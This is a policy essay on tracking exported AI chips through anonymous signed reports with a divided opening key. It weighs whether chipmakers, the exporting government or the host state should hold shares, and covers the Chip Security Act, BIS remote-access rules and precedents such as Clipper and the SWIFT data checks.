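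In another case, US prosecutors allege that a server supplier's associates sent about $2.5 billion in servers to China through a company in Bangkok. The accused allegedly used a hair dryer to peel stickers off genuine servers and put them on dummies to fool compliance officers. Signed reports would defeat that trick, since a dummy couldn't sign one even with a genuine sticker. Officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer lacked the data-centre space for so many machines. Nvidia replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is not a warning sign. According to Engadget, nobody had accused Nvidia of abetting smuggling.

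The size of the temptation is also disputed. In a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited a claim by the short seller Culper Research that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in the company's 2026 financial year, partly through illegal diversion. Short sellers gain if the share price falls, and Huang has said there is no evidence of diversion.

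If any three of five independent holders can unmask a chip, a chipmaker that is reluctant to do so does little harm by holding a share, because it can't block an unmasking on its own. An exporting government will tend to unmask chips too readily, so it and the chipmaker might restrain each other if the government could not give the company orders.

But this defence covers only the share. A chipmaker that keeps the registry can answer requests slowly, and one that issues the credentials can leave chips untraceable, whether or not it also holds a share. Internal oversight is a weak safeguard against that. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, Nvidia first said its new chief compliance officer would report to a board committee, but a week later it had the officer reporting to both Huang and the board.

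### Orders from the home state

In February 2016 a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock the iPhone of a dead attacker in San Bernardino. Apple resisted, and the government dropped the case the following month after someone else unlocked the phone, so no higher court ruled on the order. A chipmaker that held a share would have weaker grounds to refuse, because applying an existing share to one report would take far less work than writing new software. A secrecy order could also prevent the chipmaker from warning the other holders.

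The government may not even need an order, because Nvidia depends on US licences to sell its best chips in many countries. Nvidia announced the November requirement one day before Huang was due to face questions in Congress, and in the same statement it promised to apply the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to chips worldwide. Nvidia may well believe in these measures, but it is a poor check on a government whose permission it needs to sell its chips.

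Giving the share to a foreign subsidiary changes little as long as the parent company can instruct it. It is safer to treat the chipmaker's share as a second copy of the government's, as the rule requiring one holder from the exporting side and one from the host side does. The company still adds speed and a backup if the ministry loses its share. But the company's share is not independent of the government's, so counting it as a separate safeguard for the host state would be misleading.

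### Stolen keys

Manufacturers have lost secrets of this kind before. The American security company RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that show a new login code every minute or so. Each token computes its codes from a secret seed, and RSA kept copies of the seeds. Intruders entered its network in 2011 and, according to Andy Greenberg's 2021 account in *Wired*, copied the seeds from a server. That June, RSA confirmed that attackers had used stolen information in an attempted attack on the defence company Lockheed Martin. It offered to replace tokens, of which customers had tens of millions.

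The other well-known case is less certain. In 2015 *The Intercept*, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that British and American intelligence services had broken into the SIM card maker Gemalto to steal encryption keys in bulk. Gemalto's own inquiry concluded that the services had probably attacked it in 2010 and 2011, but had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. Whichever account is right, Gemalto took about four years to learn who was probably behind the intrusions.

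A divided opening key is better protected than RSA's seeds were, because a thief cannot open anything with one share and the holders can refresh their shares without recalling any chips. They would have to refresh them on a fixed schedule, since a holder may not notice a theft in time.

Splitting the opening key gives less protection if the thief already holds a share. An intelligence service whose government is one of the holders needs only t − 1 more shares, so in a 2-of-3 scheme the chipmaker's share would be enough. Splitting the opening key also doesn't protect the issuing key. Someone who stole the issuing key could admit fake chips that report from wherever the real ones are supposed to be.

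### Chips that leak their own names

A dishonest chipmaker that has kept copies of its chips' signing keys may be able to unmask a chip without an opening share or tampered chips. In direct anonymous attestation, it can compute the value N = ζ^f from the secret key f of each chip it has sold and see which value matches the one in the signature. At a tenth of a millisecond per chip, searching ten million chips takes about 17 minutes.

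If the chips generate their own keys, the maker can build them to leak those keys. Signatures of this kind typically prove knowledge of f with a number

s = r + c × f

where c can be computed by anyone from the signature, and r is a random number that the chip should choose afresh each time and keep secret. As long as r is secret, s reveals nothing about f. But suppose that the chip derives r from a master secret known to the maker and from a serial number printed in the report. To everyone else r still looks random. The maker can recompute it and solve for f = (s − r)/c. One report is then enough to identify the chip and to forge further reports in its name. Outsiders could not detect this by examining the signatures.

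Cryptographers have designed attestation schemes that keep a device anonymous even if its maker has subverted it. In *Anonymous Attestation with Subverted TPMs* (2017), Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann split the signing key between the security chip and its host computer, so that the chip never determines the final signature alone. In *Subversion-Resilient Enhanced Privacy ID* (2022), Faonio, Fiore and colleagues place a "sanitiser" between the device and the outside world. It mixes fresh randomness into each signature, which removes any hidden information but keeps the signature valid. The sanitiser holds no secrets, and several can be used in sequence, in which case only one needs a good source of randomness.

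These schemes assume that the chipmaker does not also control the host or the sanitiser. In a data centre, the operator runs the host and wants to stay anonymous, so it has a strong incentive to do this properly. But Nvidia also sells host processors and network cards for its systems, so an operator would be wise to run the sanitiser on another supplier's machine. The schemes also don't cover leaks outside the signature. A chip could still reveal its identity through the timing of its replies, or by failing to answer on certain days.

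Neither design has an opening key, which is a further obstacle for a scheme with openings. Someone would have to extend one of the designs so that the sanitiser can refresh the encrypted identity but not replace it, and then prove that the combination is secure. Even then, the design would protect only the chip's anonymity, since a subverted chip can still sign a false statement.

### Chipmakers in rival states

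Beijing could put the same pressure on Huawei that Washington can put on Nvidia. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. A scheme that covers both companies' chips should therefore count each company's share as part of its government's share.

One option is to put each company's chips in a separate group with its own opening key. Every signature would then show who made the chip, and each company would have a say only over its own products. This would favour the American side. Nvidia's chips run in data centres around the world, including some in China, while most of Huawei's AI chips are in China. The American side could therefore press to unmask chips in China, while having few chips at home that the Chinese side could press to unmask in return.

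If Nvidia and Huawei chips were in a single group, a signature would not show which company made the chip, and each company would have a say in unmasking the other's chips. Suppose Nvidia, the US government, Huawei, the Chinese government and an international agency each hold one share. If each company follows its government, the US government controls two shares, the Chinese government two and the agency one.

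| Threshold | Smallest groups that can open | Position of the agency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Any two of the three | As powerful as either state |
| 4 of 5 | The two states together | No influence |

A designer could get both results without giving the companies any shares. A 2-of-3 scheme among the two governments and the agency would produce the first, and requiring both governments to agree would produce the second. Giving the companies shares would add speed and backup copies, but it would also give a thief more places to steal from.

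Rivalry matters more for issuing. In a single group, each company could supply its own government with chips that no combination of holders can trace, and neither side could be sure the other hadn't. Each would therefore want a say in which chips the other's factory admits to the group, just as it would want to approve the other's firmware itself rather than trust the vendor.

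## Should the exporting government hold a share?

The exporting government is the state whose export law governs a chip. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, but the US government has the strongest claim to a share in unmasking them because US export law follows the goods rather than the place of manufacture.

Suppose Nvidia designs a chip in California, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, a company in Malaysia builds it into a server, and a distributor sells the server to a data centre in Thailand. Even if the chip never enters the United States, US rules cover it through the foreign direct product rule, which extends them to goods made abroad with American technology, software or machinery. BIS kept the worldwide reach of this rule when it rewrote its AI chip controls in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moving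 the server from Malaysia to Thailand counts as a re-export, and selling it on to another company in Thailand counts as an in-country transfer. Either can require a US licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also regulates the factories that make and assemble chips. In January 2025, its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added procedures for these companies to check whose chips they handle. Under the November version, they need a licence to ship certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless the chip's designer counts as "approved" or "authorized" (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). A designer headquartered in Taiwan can qualify as "authorized", but one headquartered in Israel needs individual approval from BIS.

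Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand can apply their own export laws to the same server, so an agreement that gave a share to "the exporting government" would have to name the state. For Nvidia's chips that would almost certainly be the United States, and for Huawei's it would be China.

### From a report to a buyer

Suppose BIS receives an anonymous report that places a genuine chip in Shenzhen. An opening and a lookup in the chip registry give BIS the chip's serial number. BIS can then investigate in the ordinary way, using Nvidia's sales records to identify the server maker that bought the chip, the server maker's records to identify the distributor, and the export licence to identify the approved buyer and site. Data-centre GPUs often travel in servers of eight, so one opening may well account for seven more chips. Investigators also learn which distributor's other shipments to check.

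BIS can then issue a temporary denial order, which bars a company from dealing in US-controlled goods for up to 180 days, without hearing the company first. It can also notify individual suppliers in writing that shipments to a particular customer now need a licence. Neither step recovers a chip that is already abroad, since only the host state can seize it. An opening is therefore most useful while the rest of the shipment is still in a warehouse.

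An export-control authority would want to hold the whole key because every other holder who must agree takes time and may warn the reseller. BIS could reduce the risk of a warning by scrambling the encrypted identity before sending it to the other holders and unscrambling the result, so that they wouldn't know which report they were helping to open. But then they couldn't judge whether opening it was justified, so requiring their agreement wouldn't protect anyone from an unjustified opening.

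Speed is easier to reconcile with outside approval. Under message-dependent opening, a court could issue its token in advance for a day's out-of-area reports, and BIS, as the opener, could then act the same night. Advance approval is a weaker check than a ruling on each case, but much better than no check.

A smuggler can avoid all this by keeping the chip from reporting, because an opening key only works on a report. If 1,000 chips should report in a month and only 992 do, the count shows that eight are missing but not which eight. Finding them by elimination would mean opening reports from the other 992, which would end the anonymity of every honest operator. BIS would do better to ask each operator to account for its chips. It needs a registry and the power to demand answers to do that, which a bill before Congress would give it.

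### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025. A House version followed a week later, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. In August 2025 its House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, drafted an amendment to attach it to the annual defence bill (Huizenga 2025, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (The Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). In June, Huizenga tried again to attach it to the defence bill.

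The House passed its defence bill by 219 to 206 on 22 July, eight days after Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). By November the Senate version contained the Chip Security Act, though the White House had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the act's inclusion. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. The journalist Maggie Eastland, who reported this the next day, wrote that the final text was unpublished and both chambers still had to pass it. Her sources said the bill had changed little, so the June text is the best available guide, though the negotiators may have worked from the Senate's version.

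That text, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), gives the Commerce Secretary, who oversees BIS, a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has diverted a chip to a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the Secretary names. The broad definition includes timed signals to a trusted server, on-site inventories, and regular statements by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. The bill calls these statements attestations, although no chip signs them. An operator could therefore comply without its chips ever reporting anything. Anonymous reports could also qualify if the Secretary found them convincing, and the Secretary may set different requirements for different regions and companies.

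The enforcement powers are more important for unmasking. The Secretary may verify the ownership and location of any exported chip, by whatever method seems appropriate. The Secretary may also keep what is in effect a chip registry, a record of each chip's location and current end-user, and may demand the information for it from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips.

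The final regulations may also require firms to tell BIS whenever a mechanism cannot confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip is still outside the forbidden destinations. A lack of response from the chip or signs of tampering would be enough to trigger a report. This would deal with the missing chips that can't be found with an opening key, but only if somebody knows which chip has stopped responding.

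The Secretary would have to explain how the regulations apply in countries that restrict the transfer of data abroad, and allow flexibility where local law requires it. Anonymous reports probably have their best chance under this clause. A country that won't let an operator send a named inventory to Washington might accept signatures showing only that a certain number of licensed chips are still in place.

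The Secretary could waive the requirements after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, but would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that existing export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips not covered by the Act. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

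Comparing the June text with Cotton's *Chip Security Act* (2025) shows which way the bill has moved.

| | Cotton, May 2025 | Huizenga, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification within 180 days | A way to check for diversion within a year, which can be an audit |
| Who tells BIS about problems | Licence holders, who must report credible evidence | Firms, if the final rule requires it |
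| Who supplies data for the record | Licence holders | Anyone involved, from design to transfer |
| Further study | Includes checks on workloads and ways to alter illicitly acquired chips | Names neither, but covers tampering and other ways to prevent misuse |

The power to demand information grew as the technical requirements shrank. With a complete record, BIS would know where every chip should be and could order firms to explain discrepancies. An opening share would add only the ability to identify which chip sent a report that nobody can explain.

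TSMC would not have to install mechanisms, because the June text exempts companies that make chips but don't design them. The clause on information for the record has no such exemption and explicitly mentions manufacture.

### A purpose that moves

A share given to BIS for one purpose could end up serving another. The first sign of this is that the purpose of the controls has changed quickly. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, in January 2025. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed it in November 2026. In between, according to Eastland, it let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to Chinese customers case by case, although Nvidia has since stopped those sales. A report from an H200 in Shenzhen could therefore be evidence of smuggling one year and of a lawful sale the next.

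The rule that replaced the scheme took effect on 19 November 2026 and goes well beyond location. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the data centre refuses to give enough information about its customers, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a violation (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). An operator that starts renting chips it already has in place to such companies above the limit also needs BIS's authorisation, even if it had no part in the original purchase (National Law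 Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)).

Sales of the most advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports with detailed product information. Those reports would give BIS a good start on its record even without the Act.

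Location reports can't enforce the new limit on renting out computing power, because a Thai data centre that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company still has every chip in its permitted location. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a group that has long opposed encryption back doors, makes a similar objection to the Act, that a chip in a Singapore server could be part of Google's cloud or a Chinese shell company could be training a model on it. A government with an opening key would soon want the reports to cover customers and workloads too.

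The way BIS adopted the rule is also a reason for caution. BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and it had supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already forbade such rentals, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A share held by BIS should therefore be treated as the White House's when assessing who has effective control.

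Supporters of the Act answer that its scope is narrow. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that they emphasise data-centre GPUs, and describes a draft that prohibits features able to disable a chip without due process. The June text offers less protection, stating that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware. It doesn't forbid these features, and it leaves the Secretary's other powers as they are.

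An opening key has firmer limits than the statute because it can't disable anything. What the government can learn with the key depends mainly on what the chip's firmware puts in its reports. If new firmware needs a second signature from someone the exporting government doesn't control, the government can't add information to the reports on its own.

### Review after the fact

An operator that BIS unmasked by mistake might never find out. The Act would apply two provisions of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to everything done under it. One lets the government keep confidential the information it gets from companies. The other exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies in court, though a company could still argue that BIS had exceeded its statute or violated the Constitution.

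The Act would not oblige BIS to say how many chips it had looked up, or why. Supporters can point out that it would require public consultation on the regulations and several reports to congressional committees, but those reports cover the technology and its costs. Congress would also get a detailed 30-day notice if the Secretary waived the chip-tracking requirements.

Co-holders would help make the reported number of openings reliable, even if they never refused a request. If BIS can't open a report without a contribution from an outside body, that body can count the openings and publish the total each year without naming a chip, whereas a sole holder could report any number it liked.

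### Spies and old precedents

BIS is already a target for hackers. In 2006 *The Washington Post* reported that hackers working through Chinese servers had forced the bureau to replace hundreds of computers. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login credentials and read the email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

A stolen opening key would be useless without the reports, and a thief who got both would have to open the reports one at a time. The Act's record would be much more useful to a thief because it would list each chip's location and user in readable form, and dividing the opening key would not protect it.

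The Center for Cybersecurity Policy compares the Act to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), by the AT&T researcher Matt Blaze, showed that users could lock the government out. Each message carried a field that let officials recover its key, and the receiving chip tested the field with a checksum of only 16 bits. About one random field in 65,536 would pass, so a user could try random fields until the chip accepted one that officials could not use to recover the key. The Center writes that an AT&T researcher found a flaw allowing unauthorised access through the back door, which is not quite what Blaze showed.

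The equivalent failure for an AI chip would be a signature whose encrypted identity can't be used to identify the chip. The proof attached to each group signature is meant to prevent this, so in this respect the technology has improved a great deal since 1994. Clipper's organisation is a more troubling precedent. Its designers split each chip's key between two agencies, NIST and an office of the Treasury. This made theft harder, because a thief would have needed both shares, but it gave little protection against a president, who could command both agencies. If two American agencies each held a share for AI chips, a foreign operator would have the same limited protection.

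The Center also warns that a flaw in a tracking mechanism could expose chips in American government systems, because chipmakers sell the same products at home. The June text exempts chips in the United States from its requirements and does not direct the Secretary to require anything that would meaningfully undermine their security. These provisions only partly address the risk, because a chipmaker might ship the same firmware everywhere.

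### Is tracking good enough to act on?

Eastland recalls that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's decision to require the Fleet Intelligence software for many foreign customers makes the broadest version of that claim hard to defend. But customers enter much of the software's location data themselves, so the decision doesn't prove that anyone can verify locations at scale.

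The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that measurements based on network delay are complex and often too unreliable to pinpoint a location. The Act requires only evidence that a chip is not in a forbidden country, which is easier to get in some places than others. Singapore is more than 1,900 km from Hainan, the nearest large part of China. At 100 km per millisecond of round trip, a chip that sends a signed reply to a server in Singapore within 19 milliseconds can't be in Hainan or on the mainland. Hanoi is only about 130 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to reply to a local server within 1.3 milliseconds. Ordinary network equipment can add that much delay, and so can computing the signature. The freedom to vary mechanisms by region therefore makes technical sense, and around Hanoi an inventory might be the only check that works.

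Even a good test would produce many false alarms, because most chips are where they should be. Suppose a million chips are reporting from abroad, of which 1,000 are in a forbidden country. The numbers are invented, as is a test that flags 95% of the diverted chips and 0.5% of the rest:

diverted chips flagged: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
other chips flagged: 999,000 × 0.005 = 4,995

Only 950 of the 5,945 flagged reports, or 16%, come from diverted chips. If BIS opened every flagged report, about five openings in six would unmask an operator that had done nothing wrong. Repeating the test would remove false alarms caused by a passing delay, but not those caused by a slow route that affects every measurement from the same building. A government that holds the only key has little reason to avoid needless openings, since they do it almost no harm. A second holder could insist on the repeat test before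 contributing its share of the key.

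## Should the host state hold a share?

The host state has more reason than any other government to insist on a repeat test. If five out of six openings unmask an operator that has done nothing wrong, many of those operators will be its own companies or foreign ones it persuaded to build there.

The host's claim rests on territory, because the chip, the building and the engineers are all under its law. International law also generally forbids a state to exercise its powers inside another state without permission, a rule the Permanent Court of International Justice laid down in the *Lotus* case of 1927. It is debatable whether an opening breaks that rule. Washington could say it is only decrypting, at home, a report it lawfully received. The host could answer that a machine on its soil is signing reports for a foreign government and that the machine's owner can't refuse.

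The practical objection is stronger. Unmasking a chip identifies its buyer through the registry, and that buyer may be a front company buying for the army. Unmasking even a few chips could therefore reveal some of the military and commercial secrets that anonymous reports are meant to protect.

An exporter can reply that the buyers knew the licence conditions when they ordered the chips. That is a fair argument against giving the host state a veto, but hardly an argument against telling it afterwards. Some operators may also fear the host more than the exporter. An American cloud company with a data centre abroad might rather have BIS unmask its chips than a local ministry that owns one of its competitors.

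### The H20 summons

A host state may react to the mere prospect of tracking, as China did in 2025. On 31 July its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking and location features in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator invoked China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025).

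Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", as Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia didn't address location, which was half of the complaint. In a longer statement days later, which Export Compliance Daily summarised, Nvidia distinguished optional software under the user's control, such as a phone finder, from features hardwired into a chip. An opening key falls between the two because it controls nothing, yet the user can't switch it off.

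A Chinese share would address part of the regulator's complaint, because Beijing could then take part in openings, but it would not address remote shutdown or hidden functions. The summons also came shortly after Washington said it would allow H20 sales again, and Beijing may have wanted to push buyers towards Huawei. So the summons is good evidence that a host will object to foreign tracking, but it gives little reason to think a share would satisfy the host.

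### Notice, consultation, a vote or a veto

At a minimum, the host could ask for notice after each opening. It would hold no key and could not delay an opening, but it could count the openings and protest any that looked unjustified. The notice could be delayed by 90 days so that investigators can finish first. But an opening leaves no mark on the report, so the host depends on someone else to tell it. A share holder outside the exporting government could solve this by refusing to contribute its share until the requester has filed a sealed notice with a release date.

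Under consultation, the host hears of a planned opening and may object, but its objection isn't binding. It might point out that a damaged cable has slowed every reply from that building, or that its own customs officers are already watching the warehouse. But the host also learns of the suspicion while there is still time to warn the operator. Scrambling the report wouldn't help, because the host can't comment on a report it can't identify.

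A vote gives the host state one share among several, for example one of five in a scheme where any three holders can unmask a chip. The requester can then get three contributions from the other four holders without the host ever hearing of the case, so a vote can leave the host less informed than a right to notice would. A host that accepts a vote should therefore ask for notice as well.

If the host state has a veto, nobody can open a report from its territory without its agreement. No opening rule could protect its military sites better, but the host could also use the veto to protect smugglers. Smugglers would learn which governments refuse and send their chips there, so the number of blocked cases would probably grow over time.

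### When the host is the problem

A government may block a justified opening because an official is taking bribes from the reseller, because a ministry wanted the chips, or because the state itself is breaking a treaty. If it refuses openly, the other share holders at least learn something from the refusal. Delay is harder to distinguish from ordinary bureaucracy, and a telephone call warning the operator may leave no trace.

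The United States has met the same problem in its end-use checks, in which officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether goods are where they should be. In China these visits go through the Ministry of Commerce, under a 2004 understanding between the two governments. The ministry can therefore stop a visit without refusing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) describes host governments doing this by leaving requests unanswered, preventing officials from scheduling a visit, or not scheduling one in good time.

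The US responded by penalising firms. JD Supra explains that under the policy of October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) starts to place a firm on its Unverified List if no check has taken place within 60 days of a request. Suppliers can then no longer use licence exceptions for that firm. If the host government prevents a check for another 60 days, BIS starts the process of moving the firm to the Entity List, where suppliers need a licence for the goods that its entry specifies. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that it makes no difference whether the firm or its government caused the failure. BIS justified this by saying that circumstances outside a firm's control can still put it at significant risk of acting against US interests. Getting off the Entity List is also harder than getting onto it, because the committee in charge adds firms by majority vote but removes them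 only by unanimous vote.

BIS put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List the same day, including the memory chip maker YMTC and several universities. It later removed 27 entities after verifying them, according to a law firm's alert, *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. This suggests that pressure on firms can lead governments to allow visits, although governments may have had other reasons.

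The method doesn't carry over easily to anonymous reports, because BIS must know which firm to list. If a host blocks the opening of a report from a chip in its territory, the exporter has no name to list and could only penalise every operator in the country. If the opening scheme borrowed the proof that Intel's EPID uses to exclude devices, an honest operator could have each of its chips show, under its own name, that it did not sign the suspicious report. The operator would give up its anonymity voluntarily, and the host's share would not be needed. If enough operators did this, the exporter could narrow its suspicion to the few that did not.

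### Deadlines, recusal and a second route

One remedy for delay is a deadline after which silence counts as consent. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such a rule for surprise inspections that one member demands of another. The treaty's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority of all its members; otherwise the inspection goes ahead. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Members have not used the procedure, so nobody knows how it would work under pressure.

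A legal rule that treats the host's silence as consent is not enough for a key share, because legal consent doesn't decrypt anything. If an opening needs the host's share and the host stays silent, somebody must hold a spare copy and use it after the deadline. That custodian could also use the spare early, so the host would have to trust it to be honest and to keep accurate time. A count of who effectively controls the shares should therefore assign the spare to the custodian from the first day.

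The deadline can be longer than for an inspection, because a suspect can clear a building in a week but the name in a signed report stays the same. Investigators who wait too long could still lose the chance to catch the rest of the shipment. Two days would probably be tolerable, and the 120 days of the US policy on visits would not.

Recusal means that a state under suspicion takes no part, but it can be hard to know which state that is before the chip is unmasked. If a report places a chip in Shenzhen, China would have to stand aside. But the chip may have been licensed for Malaysia, and officials there may have helped to divert it. Malaysia would still take part, because the report doesn't show this. The designer could reduce the problem if the licensed country were openly included in each report, though this would weaken anonymity somewhat where a country has few operators.

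Recusal also needs a rule on the threshold, because removing the host from a 3-of-5 scheme leaves four holders. Suppose again that each share has an independent 10% risk of falling to an attacker and each holder a 10% risk of failing to contribute. If the threshold stays at three, the chance of a wrongful opening is 0.37%, and 5.2% of justified openings fail. Lowering the threshold to two swaps these percentages.

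A designer can instead add a second route that doesn't need the host. Suppose the host's share has a weight of 2, the other four shares have a weight of 1 each, and opening a report takes a total weight of 4. The host and any two others can then open a report, and so can the other four without the host. Neither route requires accusing a state of anything. The table compares this arrangement with three simpler ones, on the same assumptions.

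| Host's position | Chance of a wrongful opening | Justified openings that fail if the host is as reliable as the rest | Justified openings that fail if the host always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No share, any 3 of the other 4 | 0.0037 | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| One vote, any 3 of 5 | 0.0086 | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Double weight, with a route around it | 0.0053 | 3.8% | 34% |
| Veto, host and any 2 of the other 4 | 0.0052 | 10% | 100% |

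Giving the host state a vote in a 3-of-5 scheme does the exporter little harm. A host that always refuses leaves the others no worse off than if it had no share, and a cooperative one makes openings more reliable. The only drawback in the table is that a thief has one more place to steal a share from. Recusing a suspected state in such a scheme therefore doesn't affect the votes, and is useful only because the state doesn't hear about the request.

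The second route protects the host much more, since the other four must all agree to override it. But under this route about a third of justified openings fail when the host is hostile, and more would fail if one of the four were the host's ally.

To guard against misuse by the host, though not obstruction, a further restriction could let its share count only towards openings that somebody else has requested. Without this rule, a host could join with two friendly holders to unmask a foreign company's chips, or ask about a smuggler's reports to learn whether anyone had noticed him. A key share carries no record of who requested the opening, so the other holders would have to enforce the rule by refusing the host's requests. That would be hard on honest hosts such as Singapore, which has investigated Megaspeed too and would have good reason to request an opening. It might be enough to let a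 host submit requests through another holder, which would decide whether to adopt them.

### Europol and the bank data

The European Union, a friendly host, has been checking American requests for payment data since 2010. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began demanding data from SWIFT, a Belgium-based company that carries payment messages between banks, to trace terrorist financing. At the time, SWIFT held the messages on servers in both Europe and the United States. From January 2010 it kept some of them only in Europe, so the Treasury needed the EU's agreement to get them.

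The European Union's *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (2010) gave Europol, the EU's police agency, the task of checking the Treasury's requests for data. The Treasury serves each request on the company and sends Europol a copy. Europol verifies that the request identifies the data clearly, shows why they are necessary, is as narrow as possible and leaves out payments within the single euro area. Europol formally has a veto, because the request binds the company in the EU only once Europol has confirmed it, and the transfer cannot go ahead if Europol does not respond.

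Europol took the work seriously at first. It told the European Parliament in 2011 that it had approved all of the first eight requests, but had asked for more information on five. It missed its 48-hour target six times and once took 16 days. According to *Implementation of the SWIFT agreement under review*, by the campaign group EDRi, Europol's own supervisory body inspected four requests and found them too abstract to tell whether they were narrow enough. It also found that the Americans had supplied much of the information orally.

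The paperwork improved, with the supporting documents growing from 51 pages to 104, according to the European Commission's *Report on the second joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2012). Europol had received 21 requests in 20 months, sought further information on three and rejected none. From December 2018 to November 2021, it handled 33 requests in an average of two days each and never needed to ask for more information, according to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022).

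This record may reflect deterrence, since the Treasury knew what Europol would accept, wrote its requests accordingly and dropped some types of message from them. But it also looks rather like a rubber stamp. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2019), thought that Europol managed the checks well overall, but found that it had not seen the Treasury's assessment of which data were necessary and relied on the Treasury's claim to have made one. Europol did not know how much data the company handed over, according to a statement by its supervisory body quoted in Statewatch's *Transfer of personal financial data by Europol to the United States*. Europol also benefits from the programme, and received almost half of the leads from all searches in the later period. The European Commission stressed that this cooperation must stay distinct from the check.

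Another set of overseers, three appointed by the company and one by the Commission, did block some searches. They review each search that Treasury analysts run on the data. Of 29,807 searches, they queried 697 and blocked 114 (under 0.4%) as too broad, and they finished every review within one working day. They could see what the analyst was looking for, while Europol judged a month's bulk data in advance. A host that checks individual openings with the report in front of it would be in the overseers' position, so its check might be more useful than Europol's.

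A divided key would avoid one weakness in the procedure. The EDPS found that nobody verified that Europol and the company had received the same request, so the procedure depended on the Treasury's honesty and care. With a divided key, each contribution works on only one report, so a requester can't show the host one report and use its contribution to open another.

The European Union also obtained some control over where the Treasury sends its findings. If the Treasury knows that they concern a citizen or resident of a member state, it generally needs that state's consent before passing them to a third country. In an emergency, it may pass them on first and inform the state as soon as possible. A state hosting AI chips might let an exporting government read the result of an opening on the same terms.

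The bank data are a favourable case, however, because no European government wanted to shield the terrorists whom the Treasury was looking for. The record shows that a willing host can check requests within two days, which removes one excuse for delay, but it does not show how a host would act if its own ministry were using the chips.

### Laws that forbid an answer

A host state's own laws can also give it a veto, even if the scheme doesn't. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval. Fines run up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in serious cases, and the authorities can suspend the business.

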